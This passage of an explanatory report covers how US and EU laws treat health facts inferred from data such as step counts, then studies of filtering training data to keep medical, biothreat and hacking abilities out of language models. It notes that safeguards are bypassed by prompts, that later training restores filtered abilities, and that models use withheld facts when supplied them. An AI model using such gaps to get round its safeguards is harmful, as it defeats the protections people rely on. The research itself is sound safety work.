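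Companies reply that they protect the data voluntarily. Ryan Howells leads the CARIN Alliance, a group of consumer and technology companies with its own code of conduct, and calls its approach "more secure than anything under HIPAA". b.well argues in *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* that many consumer privacy rights apply where HIPAA doesn't. Jodi Daniel, a former federal health technology official, thinks voluntary standards mostly deal with transparency and consent and do little to limit what companies do with the data. OpenAI's changes in 2026 fit her criticism, since the company published each set of terms but the protection still became weaker.

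Most of these arguments for easier movement would still hold if protections stayed with the record. Valdes could still combine her daughter's records in one app if the app's maker had to follow limits like a hospital's. Such a rule would burden companies that want to reuse the data and small developers that would have to pay for compliance. In August 2026, a Senate committee advanced a bill that would create HIPAA-like protections for data from apps and wearables (Johnson, 2026, *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*).

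## Do privacy laws cover health facts that are inferred?

Suppose a company that runs a walking app estimates from a customer's steps that she probably has diabetes. She has never told the company about her health, and the estimate may be wrong. HIPAA doesn't apply, because the company is neither a health care provider nor a contractor of one. Whether another privacy law covers the estimate depends on where she lives and usually on what the company does with it.

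### The Federal Trade Commission

In most of the US, the main check on this company is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Both tests apply equally to facts a company collected and facts it inferred.

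The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek fines when a company breaks a specific rule. This is one reason it turned to the Health Breach Notification Rule. In 2024 the agency amended the rule to include its earlier view that an unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach. In its published explanation, the agency also treats "emergent health data" as health information, for example facts inferred from a person's location and recent purchases.

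The rule therefore covers inferred facts, but it requires a company to notify people only after somebody obtains their data without their authorisation. A company that infers something about its own users and keeps it to itself does not have to notify them.

Between 2021 and 2023 the FTC brought four cases against health apps and websites for sharing data with other companies. Flo, a period-tracking app with more than 100 million users, had promised to keep their health information private. According to the FTC's complaint, code in the app from Facebook, Google and others sent those companies a record of what users did, under labels such as "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". Flo settled in 2021 without paying a penalty. It agreed to ask users before sharing their health information and to tell the recipients to destroy the data they had received. Two commissioners objected that the agency should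 also have used the breach rule.

In 2023 GoodRx became the first company the FTC penalised under its Health Breach Notification Rule. GoodRx had listed people who bought particular drugs, including drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure. It uploaded their contact details to Facebook, which matched the details to accounts so that GoodRx could show those people health adverts. The FTC's order barred GoodRx from sharing health data for advertising. The maker of Premom, an ovulation tracker, paid a $100,000 federal penalty for passing on data about users' fertility and pregnancies, and a total of $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia.

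The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, came closest to addressing inferred health facts. BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy, and asked it to find similar people and show them adverts. According to the FTC, this brought in tens of thousands of paying users. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million in customer refunds, and the order restricted what it could share. The settlement gave nothing to the people Facebook picked out as likely to want therapy, although a model had guessed at their mental health.

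The FTC has challenged inferences directly, but only when a company sold them. In December 2024 it accused the location-data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's medical decisions, religion and politics. Gravy had drawn the inferences from the locations of people's phones, and none of those people had signed up as its customers.

These cases leave a gap for a company that makes inferences about its own users and uses those inferences itself. If its privacy policy mentions that it derives "insights" from activity data, a deception case is difficult. An unfairness case needs substantial injury. In 2023 the FTC showed such injury from a company's own use of predictions when it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Staff acting on false matches had followed customers around shops, searched them and accused them of theft.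 A wrong guess about diabetes that changes which adverts a person sees would be much harder to present as an injury.

The FTC has also enforced rules on consumer health data less aggressively under the Trump administration than under the previous one, according to Healthcare Dive. Melissa Levine, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the publication that it is "not necessarily clear" what the current FTC expects of organisations.

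### Washington State's answer

Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023), whose main provisions took effect in March 2024, covers inferred health facts much more directly. It defines consumer health data as information that identifies a person's past, present or future health status. The definition expressly includes health information that a company derives from non-health information, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data", by any means including machine learning.

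The Act also defines collecting data to include inferring it. The walking-app company therefore collects health data when it estimates that a customer has diabetes, even though she gave it no new information. It needs her consent, unless the estimate is necessary for a product or service she asked for. To sell the estimate, it needs a separate signed authorisation.

Under the state attorney general's guidance, a record that someone bought toilet paper is ordinarily not health data, but a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" is, even if the retailer worked it out from ordinary purchases, as Target did. Receipts that fall outside the Act can therefore come under it once the retailer uses them to identify who is pregnant.

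It is less clear whether raw step counts are protected before anyone draws an inference from them. The Act covers measurements of bodily functions, and under the attorney general's guidance, an app that tracks digestion or perspiration collects health data. Step counts might well qualify by the same reasoning, but walking is also an ordinary way of getting around.

### Other states

Nevada passed a similar law in 2023 with nearly the same wording on inferred data. It covers information that a company uses to identify someone's health status, and excludes shopping habits that a company doesn't use this way. Connecticut and Maryland do not list proxies, but they also define consumer health data by how a company uses it. Connecticut's 2023 definition covers data used to identify a person's condition or diagnosis, and Maryland's covers data used to identify a person's health status. A diabetes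 estimate probably falls within both. Virginia's 2025 law expressly includes inferred data but covers only reproductive and sexual health.

About twenty states have general privacy laws, many of which give extra protection to only a narrow kind of health data. Virginia's, for example, requires consent to process data "revealing" a mental or physical health diagnosis. A lawyer could argue that step counts reveal the diagnosis of a customer whose doctor has already found diabetes. The argument fails if nobody has diagnosed her, although she may then have more reason to object, because the company could learn of her diabetes before she does. Indiana's law covers only a diagnosis "made by a health care provider", which almost certainly excludes a model's estimate.

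Colorado and California have gone further within their general privacy laws. Under Colorado's regulations, "sensitive data inferences" include inferences used to indicate a health condition. A company needs consent for these unless the inference is obvious, the person is over 13, and the company deletes the result within 24 hours, doesn't share it and uses it for nothing else. The exception fits an app that reacts to something a user has just done, but not one that keeps a risk score.

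California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask a company for their personal information are entitled to the inferences it has drawn about them, including those it generated internally. Californians can also tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive information, but only if the company uses it to infer characteristics about them. They therefore have to tell the company to limit an inference that would need their consent first in Washington, and most won't know there is anything to limit.

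### Can a person sue?

Individuals can sue under Washington's Act. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes that similar laws in Connecticut and Nevada give them no such right. The first major lawsuit came on 10 February 2025, nearly a year after the Act's main provisions took effect, although companies had expected many when it passed.

In *Maxwell v. Amazon*, the plaintiff alleges that Amazon's advertising code in other companies' apps quietly collected users' locations. *Amazon SDK Consumer Data Collection Litigation*, by the plaintiff's lawyers at Keller Rohrback, lists the Weather Channel and OfferUp, a second-hand marketplace, among the apps. Proskauer's *My Health, My Dollar* (2025) adds that Amazon allegedly used the data for targeted advertising and sold it, both without valid consent. Keller Rohrback's summary reports no ruling.

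The case is an imperfect test of whether a law can govern inferences. The Act's definition covers inferred data separately from precise location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health care. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington’s My Health My Data Privacy Law* notes that the complaint doesn't allege that Amazon linked locations to an individual or identified places such as clinics. The plaintiff argues only that location can give insight into someone's health. If a court accepted that, nearly all location data would count as health data. If it required proof that Amazon had drawn the inference, plaintiffs would have to show what happened on Amazon's computers, usually before they could demand any documents.

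According to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025), suits under the Act go through Washington's consumer protection statute. A plaintiff must therefore also show an injury to business or property, and distress at having a company guess one's illness isn't enough. The plaintiff in *Maxwell* argues that she lost the market value of her data. The same federal court accepted a similar theory in a 2024 case against Costco.

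Federal courts can be stricter still. In August 2026, a California federal court dismissed a suit over more than 150 tracking tools on a United Healthcare website. According to Baker Donelson's *No Sensitive Data, No Standing*, the court held that the plaintiff had no standing without showing that the trackers had captured something "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private". The ruling is not about Washington's Act, but its reasoning is a problem for anyone suing over proxy data, because steps, locations and purchases are rarely embarrassing in themselves, and the private fact appears only when a model infers it from them.

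### New York's second attempt

New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025 that covered "any inference drawn or derived" about a person's health (Rios, 2025, *Digital Diagnosis*). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December, after a coalition of businesses had complained that its definitions were too broad and its limits on processing too burdensome. Inside Privacy's *New York Governor Vetoes Restrictive Health Privacy Law* points out that the bill protected anyone physically present in New York, and that a company that doesn't track its customers' locations has no way to know who is there.

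The legislature tried again with the New York State Senate's *New York Health Information Privacy Act* (2026). The bill's language on inferred data, including the reference to machine learning, comes almost word for word from Washington's Act. Like the earlier bill, it protects people who are only passing through the state. It would bar companies from selling regulated health information, and would let them process it only with the person's authorisation or where "strictly necessary" for a listed purpose.

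Two of those purposes matter for training. A company could process health information to develop or improve a specific product the person had asked for. It could also do so for its internal operations, but those exclude research and development. It could probably use a customer's step counts to make her walking app more accurate, but would need her authorisation to build a diabetes model for another product. That authorisation would expire within a year, and the company couldn't deny her the app or charge her more if she refused.

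The bill's test for de-identified information is also stricter than HIPAA's Safe Harbor method. Information passes only if it cannot reasonably be used to infer anything about an identifiable person or be linked to one. Safe Harbor has no test for what someone could infer from the remaining data.

The bill dropped a possible penalty of up to 20 percent of a company's New York revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *NYHIPA Returns in 2026* (2026). Courts could instead impose up to $15,000 per violation, and only the state attorney general could sue. The firm warned that the bill could meet the same opposition because the changes were limited.

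The NYCLU announced the bill's passage in June (*State Legislature Passes New York Health Information Privacy Act*, 2026). The telehealth industry group ATA Action (2026) wrote to Governor Hochul on 1 July asking for another veto. On its campaign page *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*, the ACLU urges her to sign it. If she does, the bill will take effect six months later.

### The Senate's bill

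The Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097) would be the first broad federal law on health data outside HIPAA. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the bill in November 2025. The committee approved a rewritten version 22–0 on 30 July 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, as Cassidy introduced it, keeps much of HIPAA's definition of health information but does not require the information to come from a provider, insurer, employer or billing clearinghouse. The information must identify a person, or reasonably be able to, and relate to their past, present or future health. The bill would bind any company that decides why and how to process such information, except those HIPAA already covers. It would instruct HHS to write rules at least as protective as HIPAA's.

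The bill does not mention inference. But an estimate that a named customer probably has diabetes plainly relates to her health, and an estimate that she will develop it relates to her future health. HHS would have to read the words unnaturally to exclude either. Step counts are a harder case, because they relate to health in the broad sense that almost everything does.

The committee's version also strengthens the bill's AI provisions. The original directed HHS to publish guidance on how HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard applies to AI. That standard generally limits an organisation's use of health information to what its purpose requires. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) explains that HHS would now have to issue binding regulations covering data used to train, validate and operate models, and review them at least every three years. Including operation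 matters for inference, because a rule limited to training would govern how a company built its diabetes model but not how many customers' step counts it later fed in.

The practical effect would depend on how HHS interprets necessity. A developer can nearly always argue that more data makes a model better, and the results from Google's SensorFM would support this. But StepFM needed only a fraction of its labelled examples, so a strict regulator could ask why a company needed more.

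The rewritten bill would also limit how records can leave HIPAA's protection. For data under the bill, companies could no longer rely on Safe Harbor alone for de-identification and would need at least an expert's determination. The bill would ban re-identification outright and require written authorisation before a company sells or licenses health information.

The committee removed one duty that would have applied directly to fitness products. Under the original bill, a company whose technology generated "wellness data," which included step counts, would have had to warn each user beforehand that HIPAA didn't protect the data, and offer a way to opt out. Alston & Bird reports that the new version omits this requirement and a similar notice for patients who move their hospital records to an app.

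There is a case for removing the notice. Once federal rules protect health data held by apps, telling users that HIPAA doesn't cover it could mislead them into thinking nothing does. Users also tend to tap past warnings of this kind, and a pedometer is no use to someone who opts out of generating data. The case for keeping the notice is mainly about timing. It would have applied one year after enactment, while HHS would have 18 months to write the main rules, and companies would probably get more time after that to comply. Users would spend at least part of this period without either the notice or the protection. And if HHS decides that raw step counts are not health information, the only provision that named them will have been removed with no protection in return.

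The bill is unlikely to pass this year. It went onto the Senate's calendar on 4 August, the last action listed by the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans, and neither chamber has voted on it. If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it must start again. Alston & Bird considers the unanimous vote a strong sign of bipartisan support, but expects trouble getting time on the Senate floor. According to Healthcare Dive, earlier federal privacy bills have failed over whether to override state laws and whether to let individuals sue. Cassidy's original bill would have left stricter state laws such as Washington's in place, according to the Senate HELP Committee's summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, and relied on civil penalties for enforcement.

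### The European position

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers every kind of personal data, whatever type of organisation handles it. It therefore has no direct equivalent of the gap that leaves fertility apps outside HIPAA. Inferences count as personal data too. In 2017 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *Nowak* that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data, because they express an opinion about the candidate. A model's guess about a customer's blood sugar is a similar kind of opinion, and it is her personal data even if it is wrong.

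The GDPR gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 bans processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or scientific research with safeguards. The regulation's definition of health data requires that the data "reveal" something about a person's health status, so whether it covers inferred health facts depends largely on how directly the data must reveal them.

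The Court answered this in August 2022 in C-184/20, a case about declarations of interests rather than health. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests and published parts of the declarations online, and one director objected. Each declaration names the person's spouse or partner, and a reader can deduce sexual orientation from the name. The Court held that publishing data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through "comparison or deduction", counts as processing special-category data.

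In July 2023 the Court applied this to profiling, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Meta collected data about the other websites and apps that Facebook users visited, some of which concerned sensitive subjects. The Court held that Article 9 applies if the data reveal sensitive information about someone, whether or not it is correct and whether or not the company was trying to find it out. This is the biggest difference from American law. The Nevada and Connecticut laws apply when a company uses data to identify facts about someone's health, whereas the Court looked at what the data could show.

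The Court went further in October 2024, in *Lindenapotheke*. It ruled that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though it was only probable, not certain, that the customers would take the medicines themselves. A competitor had sued a German pharmacist over the handling of these orders, which customers placed through Amazon's marketplace. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had argued that the orders were not health data, since a customer might be buying for a relative or keeping the medicine just in case.

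A diabetes estimate is also a probability, so *Lindenapotheke* makes it very difficult to argue that a model's output is too uncertain to count as health data. The Court has not said how probable an inference must be. Szpunar worried that health data would otherwise have no natural limit, and research on proxies supports this concern, since the words people use on Facebook predict diabetes to some degree. If everything that correlates with illness needs explicit consent, companies will ask for consent constantly and users will grant it without reading. Regulators might also quietly enforce the rule only in the worst cases, leaving everyone else unsure whether it will be enforced against them.

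In 2015, the group of national data protection regulators that advised on EU privacy law before the GDPR considered when data from health apps become health data. It thought an app was probably not processing health data if it only counted the steps in a single walk and couldn't combine them with other data about the user. StepFM uses a week of steps, far more than a single walk. Once a company draws a conclusion about someone's health or health risk, that conclusion is health data, even if it is wrong.

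Under these rules, the walking app's company would need the customer's explicit consent to estimate whether she has diabetes, and arguably also to keep months of detailed step data that could show it. The GDPR therefore allows a company to infer illness if it asks for consent clearly and separately and the customer agrees. If she refuses, the GDPR still protects her from that company's inferences, even if the company learned the correlation between steps and diabetes from other people.

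The GDPR also restricts automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court held that calculating a probability about a person can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the result. A firm that sold diabetes risk scores to insurers could therefore be responsible for the insurers' decisions as well as its own calculation.

Legal protection is weaker at the training stage. A developer can train a diabetes model on data from volunteers who gave explicit consent, or on records used under the research exception. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took the view that a model trained on personal data may be anonymous if nobody could reasonably extract people's data from it. The GDPR would not apply when one company passed such a model to another, but it would apply again when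 somebody used the model on an identifiable person.

### A lawful route to European records

The EU is also making health data easier to use. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, will require hospitals, makers of wellness apps and other holders of health data to make it available for approved purposes. The smallest firms are exempt. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

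A company or other applicant must get a permit from a national body and work with the data inside a secure computing environment. It normally sees anonymised data, or data without names if its purpose requires more detail, and may take out only anonymous results. Training and testing algorithms is an approved purpose. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising, to try to identify anyone, or to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them a job or raising their insurance premium. People can opt out of having their data used this way.

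This reduces the incentive for arbitrage, because a developer that can lawfully train on a country's hospital records, perhaps alongside its wellness data, has less need to use proxies. The permit governs the developer's access to the data and its use of them, but it is less clear what limits would apply to the model outside the secure environment if the developer later licensed it to an advertiser.

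The regulation sets stricter rules for an app's own link to medical records. If an app's maker claims it works with electronic health record systems, the app must carry a label showing that it meets certain requirements. Data from the app can enter a person's health record only if the person agrees. No comparable rules apply to apps that never connect to those systems, so a standalone walking app is covered mainly by the GDPR.

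### The omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws, known as the digital omnibus, which is still pending. A leaked earlier draft would have limited most special categories to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly. This would have undone much of the Court's case law since 2022, and most inferences from step counts or purchases would have lost their extra protection. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal.

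One of the other changes that survived would create a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data left over in AI training. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove what they found. If removing it took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from affecting the model's outputs or reaching anyone else.

Supporters of the exception can reasonably say that the present rule is unworkable for large models. Anyone who trains on web text will pick up facts about people's illnesses and can't ask each person for explicit consent. The exception seems a poor fit for a model built to infer illness, since its developer intends it to produce that output. It could still help a developer who pretrains on step counts with no particular condition in mind and later adds a diabetes classifier.

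The proposal would also treat information as personal only for an organisation that has means reasonably likely to identify the person. If two companies held the same step counts, the GDPR might apply to only one of them. Protection would depend on who holds the data, which is part of what makes HIPAA easy to avoid.

### What each law would do about the estimate

The walking-app company can keep the diabetes estimate, pass it on, or build a model and apply it to someone else. The laws differ most over keeping the estimate.

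| Law | Which estimates it catches | Which it misses |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Those a hospital or insurer makes about its patients or members | Those made by a company outside the health system |
| FTC Act and breach rule | Those a company discloses without authorisation, sells unfairly, or makes in breach of a promise | Those it keeps for its own use, unless it misleads people or causes substantial injury |
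| Washington and Nevada | Those that link an identifiable person to a health condition, whatever data they came from | Those the person consented to, or that a requested service needs |
| State laws limited to a diagnosis | Perhaps those that reveal a diagnosis a doctor has made | Nearly all estimates about undiagnosed people |
| New York's bill, if signed | Much the same as Washington's, with a ban on sale | Those the person authorised, or that are strictly necessary |
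| S. 3097, if enacted | Probably any that relate to an identifiable person's health | Depends on the rules HHS writes |
| GDPR | Those that reveal a person's health even indirectly, whether or not they are correct | Those the person explicitly consented to, or that fall under another exception |

These laws all protect identifiable people, so none of them restricts the use of the correlation between steps and diabetes itself once a developer has learned it. Washington's Act would apply to the company when it scores a Washington resident, and the GDPR when it scores someone in Europe. The hospital or volunteers whose data trained the model have no say in that scoring.

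A company could also avoid making an explicit estimate. An advertising system that learns to show glucose monitors to the people most likely to click on them may end up choosing people who walk little and sleep badly. It never records that anyone has diabetes, and its engineers may not know that it has found people who do. In Washington, a court would have to decide whether such a system "processes" data to associate a person with a condition. European law is more likely to cover it, because the Court of Justice's ruling on Meta makes the company's intentions irrelevant, but a regulator would still have to show what the system had learned.

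## Can a frontier model acquire a withheld capability from other data?

Proxies are also a problem for developers trying to keep a capability out of a large language model. When they filter a dangerous subject out of the training data, they need to know whether the model can still learn it from the remaining data.

Filtering training data appeals to developers because the other safeguards act on a finished model. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a second model that screens questions and answers, but people keep finding prompts that get past both. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can also change it, and the developer can't recall the copies. A model that never learned a subject can provide much less information about it. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) note that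 most leading labs already do some basic filtering for safety.

A filter can fail by leakage, when it misses some of the material on the banned subject. Even if it catches everything, it can fail if text on related subjects contains enough for the model to reconstruct what is missing. A model trained on no medical text might still learn some medicine from biology and chemistry, much as StepFM learned about diabetes from footsteps. In practice, reconstruction is hard to tell from leakage because nobody can read billions of documents to check that the filter caught everything.

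### Scraps of French in GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave an early sign of how little data a model needs to acquire a capability. OpenAI wanted English text and removed web pages in other languages, but some of the English pages still contained scraps of French, such as "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile". OpenAI found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 could still produce basic French when prompted with examples, and could translate French into English, though badly.

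Most of GPT-2's knowledge of French probably came from leakage. English shares a lot of vocabulary with French, so a model that had never seen French might guess that "imbecile" is an insult, but it could hardly guess that "ne suis pas" means "am not". OpenAI filtered whole pages, so every French phrase on an otherwise English page stayed in the training data. Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-2, and Neil Rathi cite this case as a reason to filter smaller pieces of text.

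### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that had learned biology but not medicine. The two subjects overlap heavily, so if related material can make up for missing material, it has a good chance of doing so here.

Their filter works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. To label tokens as medical, they used a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one topic. About 600 of the features responded to medical topics. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated one. The second condition lets the label cover whole phrases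 such as "insert the catheter". Running this tool over the entire training set would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to imitate its labels. The small model reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

One page in Rathi and Radford's data praises a hydroponic farm and mentions in passing that sterile growing conditions reduce the risk of E. coli and salmonella. A document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the sentence about disease, while a token filter can hide a few words and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced ability in biology less.

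They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. Some models received the full text, some received it without the medical documents, and some with the medical tokens blanked out. The largest filtered models scored at about chance level on two medical exams, one drawn from Indian entrance tests and one modelled on the US licensing exam. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' ability in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When asked common health questions, one model trained with blanked-out tokens began its answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Another language model rated the answers from these models at most a tenth as correct as those from the unfiltered model.

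Rathi and Radford also expressed the effect of filtering as a reduction in computing power. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles equally well. The largest model with blanked-out tokens predicted them no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When the filter removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth.

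The gap also widened as the models grew. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Loss usually falls as a power of the computing used in training, C. Suppose that on medical text the unfiltered models follow the first line below and the filtered models follow the second:

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)

filtered loss = b × C^(−β)

Here β is smaller than α, because a model that sees little medical text improves at medicine more slowly. If C₀ is the computing that gives an unfiltered model the same loss as a filtered model trained with C, then setting the two losses equal gives:

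C / C₀ = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The left side is the slowdown, which rises with computing, C, whenever β is smaller than α. If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in C would make the slowdown ten times larger. In this experiment, the unfiltered models gained medical ability from scale much faster than the filtered ones, although a developer might expect a bigger model to be better at filling gaps from neighbouring text.

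The figure of 7,000 is less precise than it looks. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so a gap this large probably depends on extending a trend line to models smaller than any in the study. Rathi and Radford also cleaned the medical test articles with the same labelling method they used to build the filter, so the test measures loss on exactly the kind of words the filter hides. The exam results are a more independent check, but they exist only for the largest models because the smaller ones did too badly on the exams even without a filter.

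Biology text did not make up for the missing medical text, at least not enough for the models to pass an exam. One reason may be that many medical facts can't be worked out from other knowledge. Someone could understand a disease completely and still not know which brand-name drug treats it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some training text improves an ability without containing any knowledge of the subject. A filter for medical content would leave that text in, but the text seems to have had little effect in models of this size.

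Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse dangerous questions, as critics of filtering have argued. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with blanked-out tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that the model with blanked-out tokens only had to separate words it had seen from words it had not. This works for one subject as a whole, but the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have them answer questions on one and refuse the other.

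### Biology text and viral sequences

By 2025 the leading AI companies were warning that their models might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training do so. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested filtering on text much closer to that concern, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

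The filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. About 92 percent of documents contain too few of them to need a closer look, and a small classifier can read the rest. This screening took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword check flagged, about 8 percent of the total, including a good deal of harmless science.

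The filtered models did badly on a public set of multiple-choice questions, which experts wrote to test knowledge related to biological threats without including anything dangerous. Their performance in other subjects didn't measurably drop. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the same questions correctly, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached that level and spent the rest of their budget on filtering. The experiment therefore can't show how a much stronger model would perform with the same data removed.

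Filtering removed stored facts from the models but not their ability to read and apply a text, so they could still use information on the missing subject when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A developer who relies on filtering alone therefore has to assume that users can't find the facts elsewhere.

Developers of biological models have filtered sequences instead of text. The company EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of the training data for the public version of ESM3, a protein model it released in 2024. The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a DNA model, in 2025, and left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes plants, animals and people. Both teams reported that their models performed poorly on the excluded sequences. Evo 2's training data included viruses that infect bacteria, but these were evidently too distantly related to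 the excluded viruses to make up for their absence.

Later training can restore some of the ability that filtering removed, which is one reason some researchers also want to restrict access to the most sensitive biological data.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, reported a much smaller effect from filtering. Its open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor as a version of K3 with far more post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

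*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training continued, although nobody had set out to train it for that. Moonshot traced the ability to some security material mixed into the general data used midway through training and to some practice tasks that concerned security. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

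It also trained a version without the cuts, which makes the effect measurable. The test uses real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and a model passes a task if it produces a working exploit within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for these two versions and for two other models:

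| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Extra training without Moonshot's cuts raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model could not solve doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

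In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrower goal than removing all hacking ability. According to Maier, the company compares K3.1 Pro with closed models that have been public for at least three months and says it remains behind them. A cut of 9.5 points may be enough to meet this goal, since it only has to keep the model behind others that people can already use. Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that seldom get a security review.

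The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the released model and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) that it matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and it thinks that gap has broadly held. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, so removing the security data doesn't seem to have put it further behind than an open-weight model would normally be.

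This is a problem for any rule that depends on training data. If a law had required Moonshot to remove hacking material from post-training, the company could have shown that it complied, even though the model would still write working exploits for four out of five flaws. A test of the finished model would have revealed that ability.

### Why did filtering work so much better for medicine?

Medicine fell to chance and hacking fell by a tenth. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

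| Study or model | Size | Removed material | When the developer removed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion parameters | Medical text | Before any training | About chance on medical exams |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text on biology with harmful uses | Before any training | Low scores on threat-related questions |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | Security data and tasks | After pretraining | 81% of hacking tasks solved, against 90.5% |

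No published experiment separates these differences, so what follows is interpretation.

Timing is probably the simplest explanation. The small models were trained without the withheld subject, except for whatever slipped through the filter. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. Maier's summary doesn't suggest that Moonshot filtered K3's pretraining text, and a few trillion words of web text would include plenty of security blogs and bug reports. If timing is the explanation, Moonshot withheld only further data on a subject the model had already seen, and K3.1 Pro is weak evidence of what filtering from the start could do.

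But timing doesn't explain the jump from 33.3 to 81 percent, which came after the cuts, during training on material that Moonshot had tried to clear of security content. K3.1 Pro must have either learned something from ordinary coding practice that made it better at exploiting flaws, or learned to make better use of what K3 had picked up earlier.

Hacking overlaps with coding much more than medicine overlaps with biology. A programmer who can trace why a program crashes already has some of the skill needed to work out how an attacker could crash it on purpose, and no filter can remove that skill without also removing the ability to debug. The hacking test also gives the model the program's source code and a short hint, so most of the facts it needs are in the question, whereas a medical exam requires the candidate to know the facts already. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that their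 filtered models could not recall the missing facts but could use them when someone provided them.

If this is right, filtering should work well for subjects that are mostly facts and poorly for those that are mostly skill. Biological threats are in between. A model can't deduce the measured properties of a particular virus from general biology, but it may be able to help someone plan or troubleshoot an experiment, because that kind of reasoning appears throughout the science a developer wants to keep in the training data.

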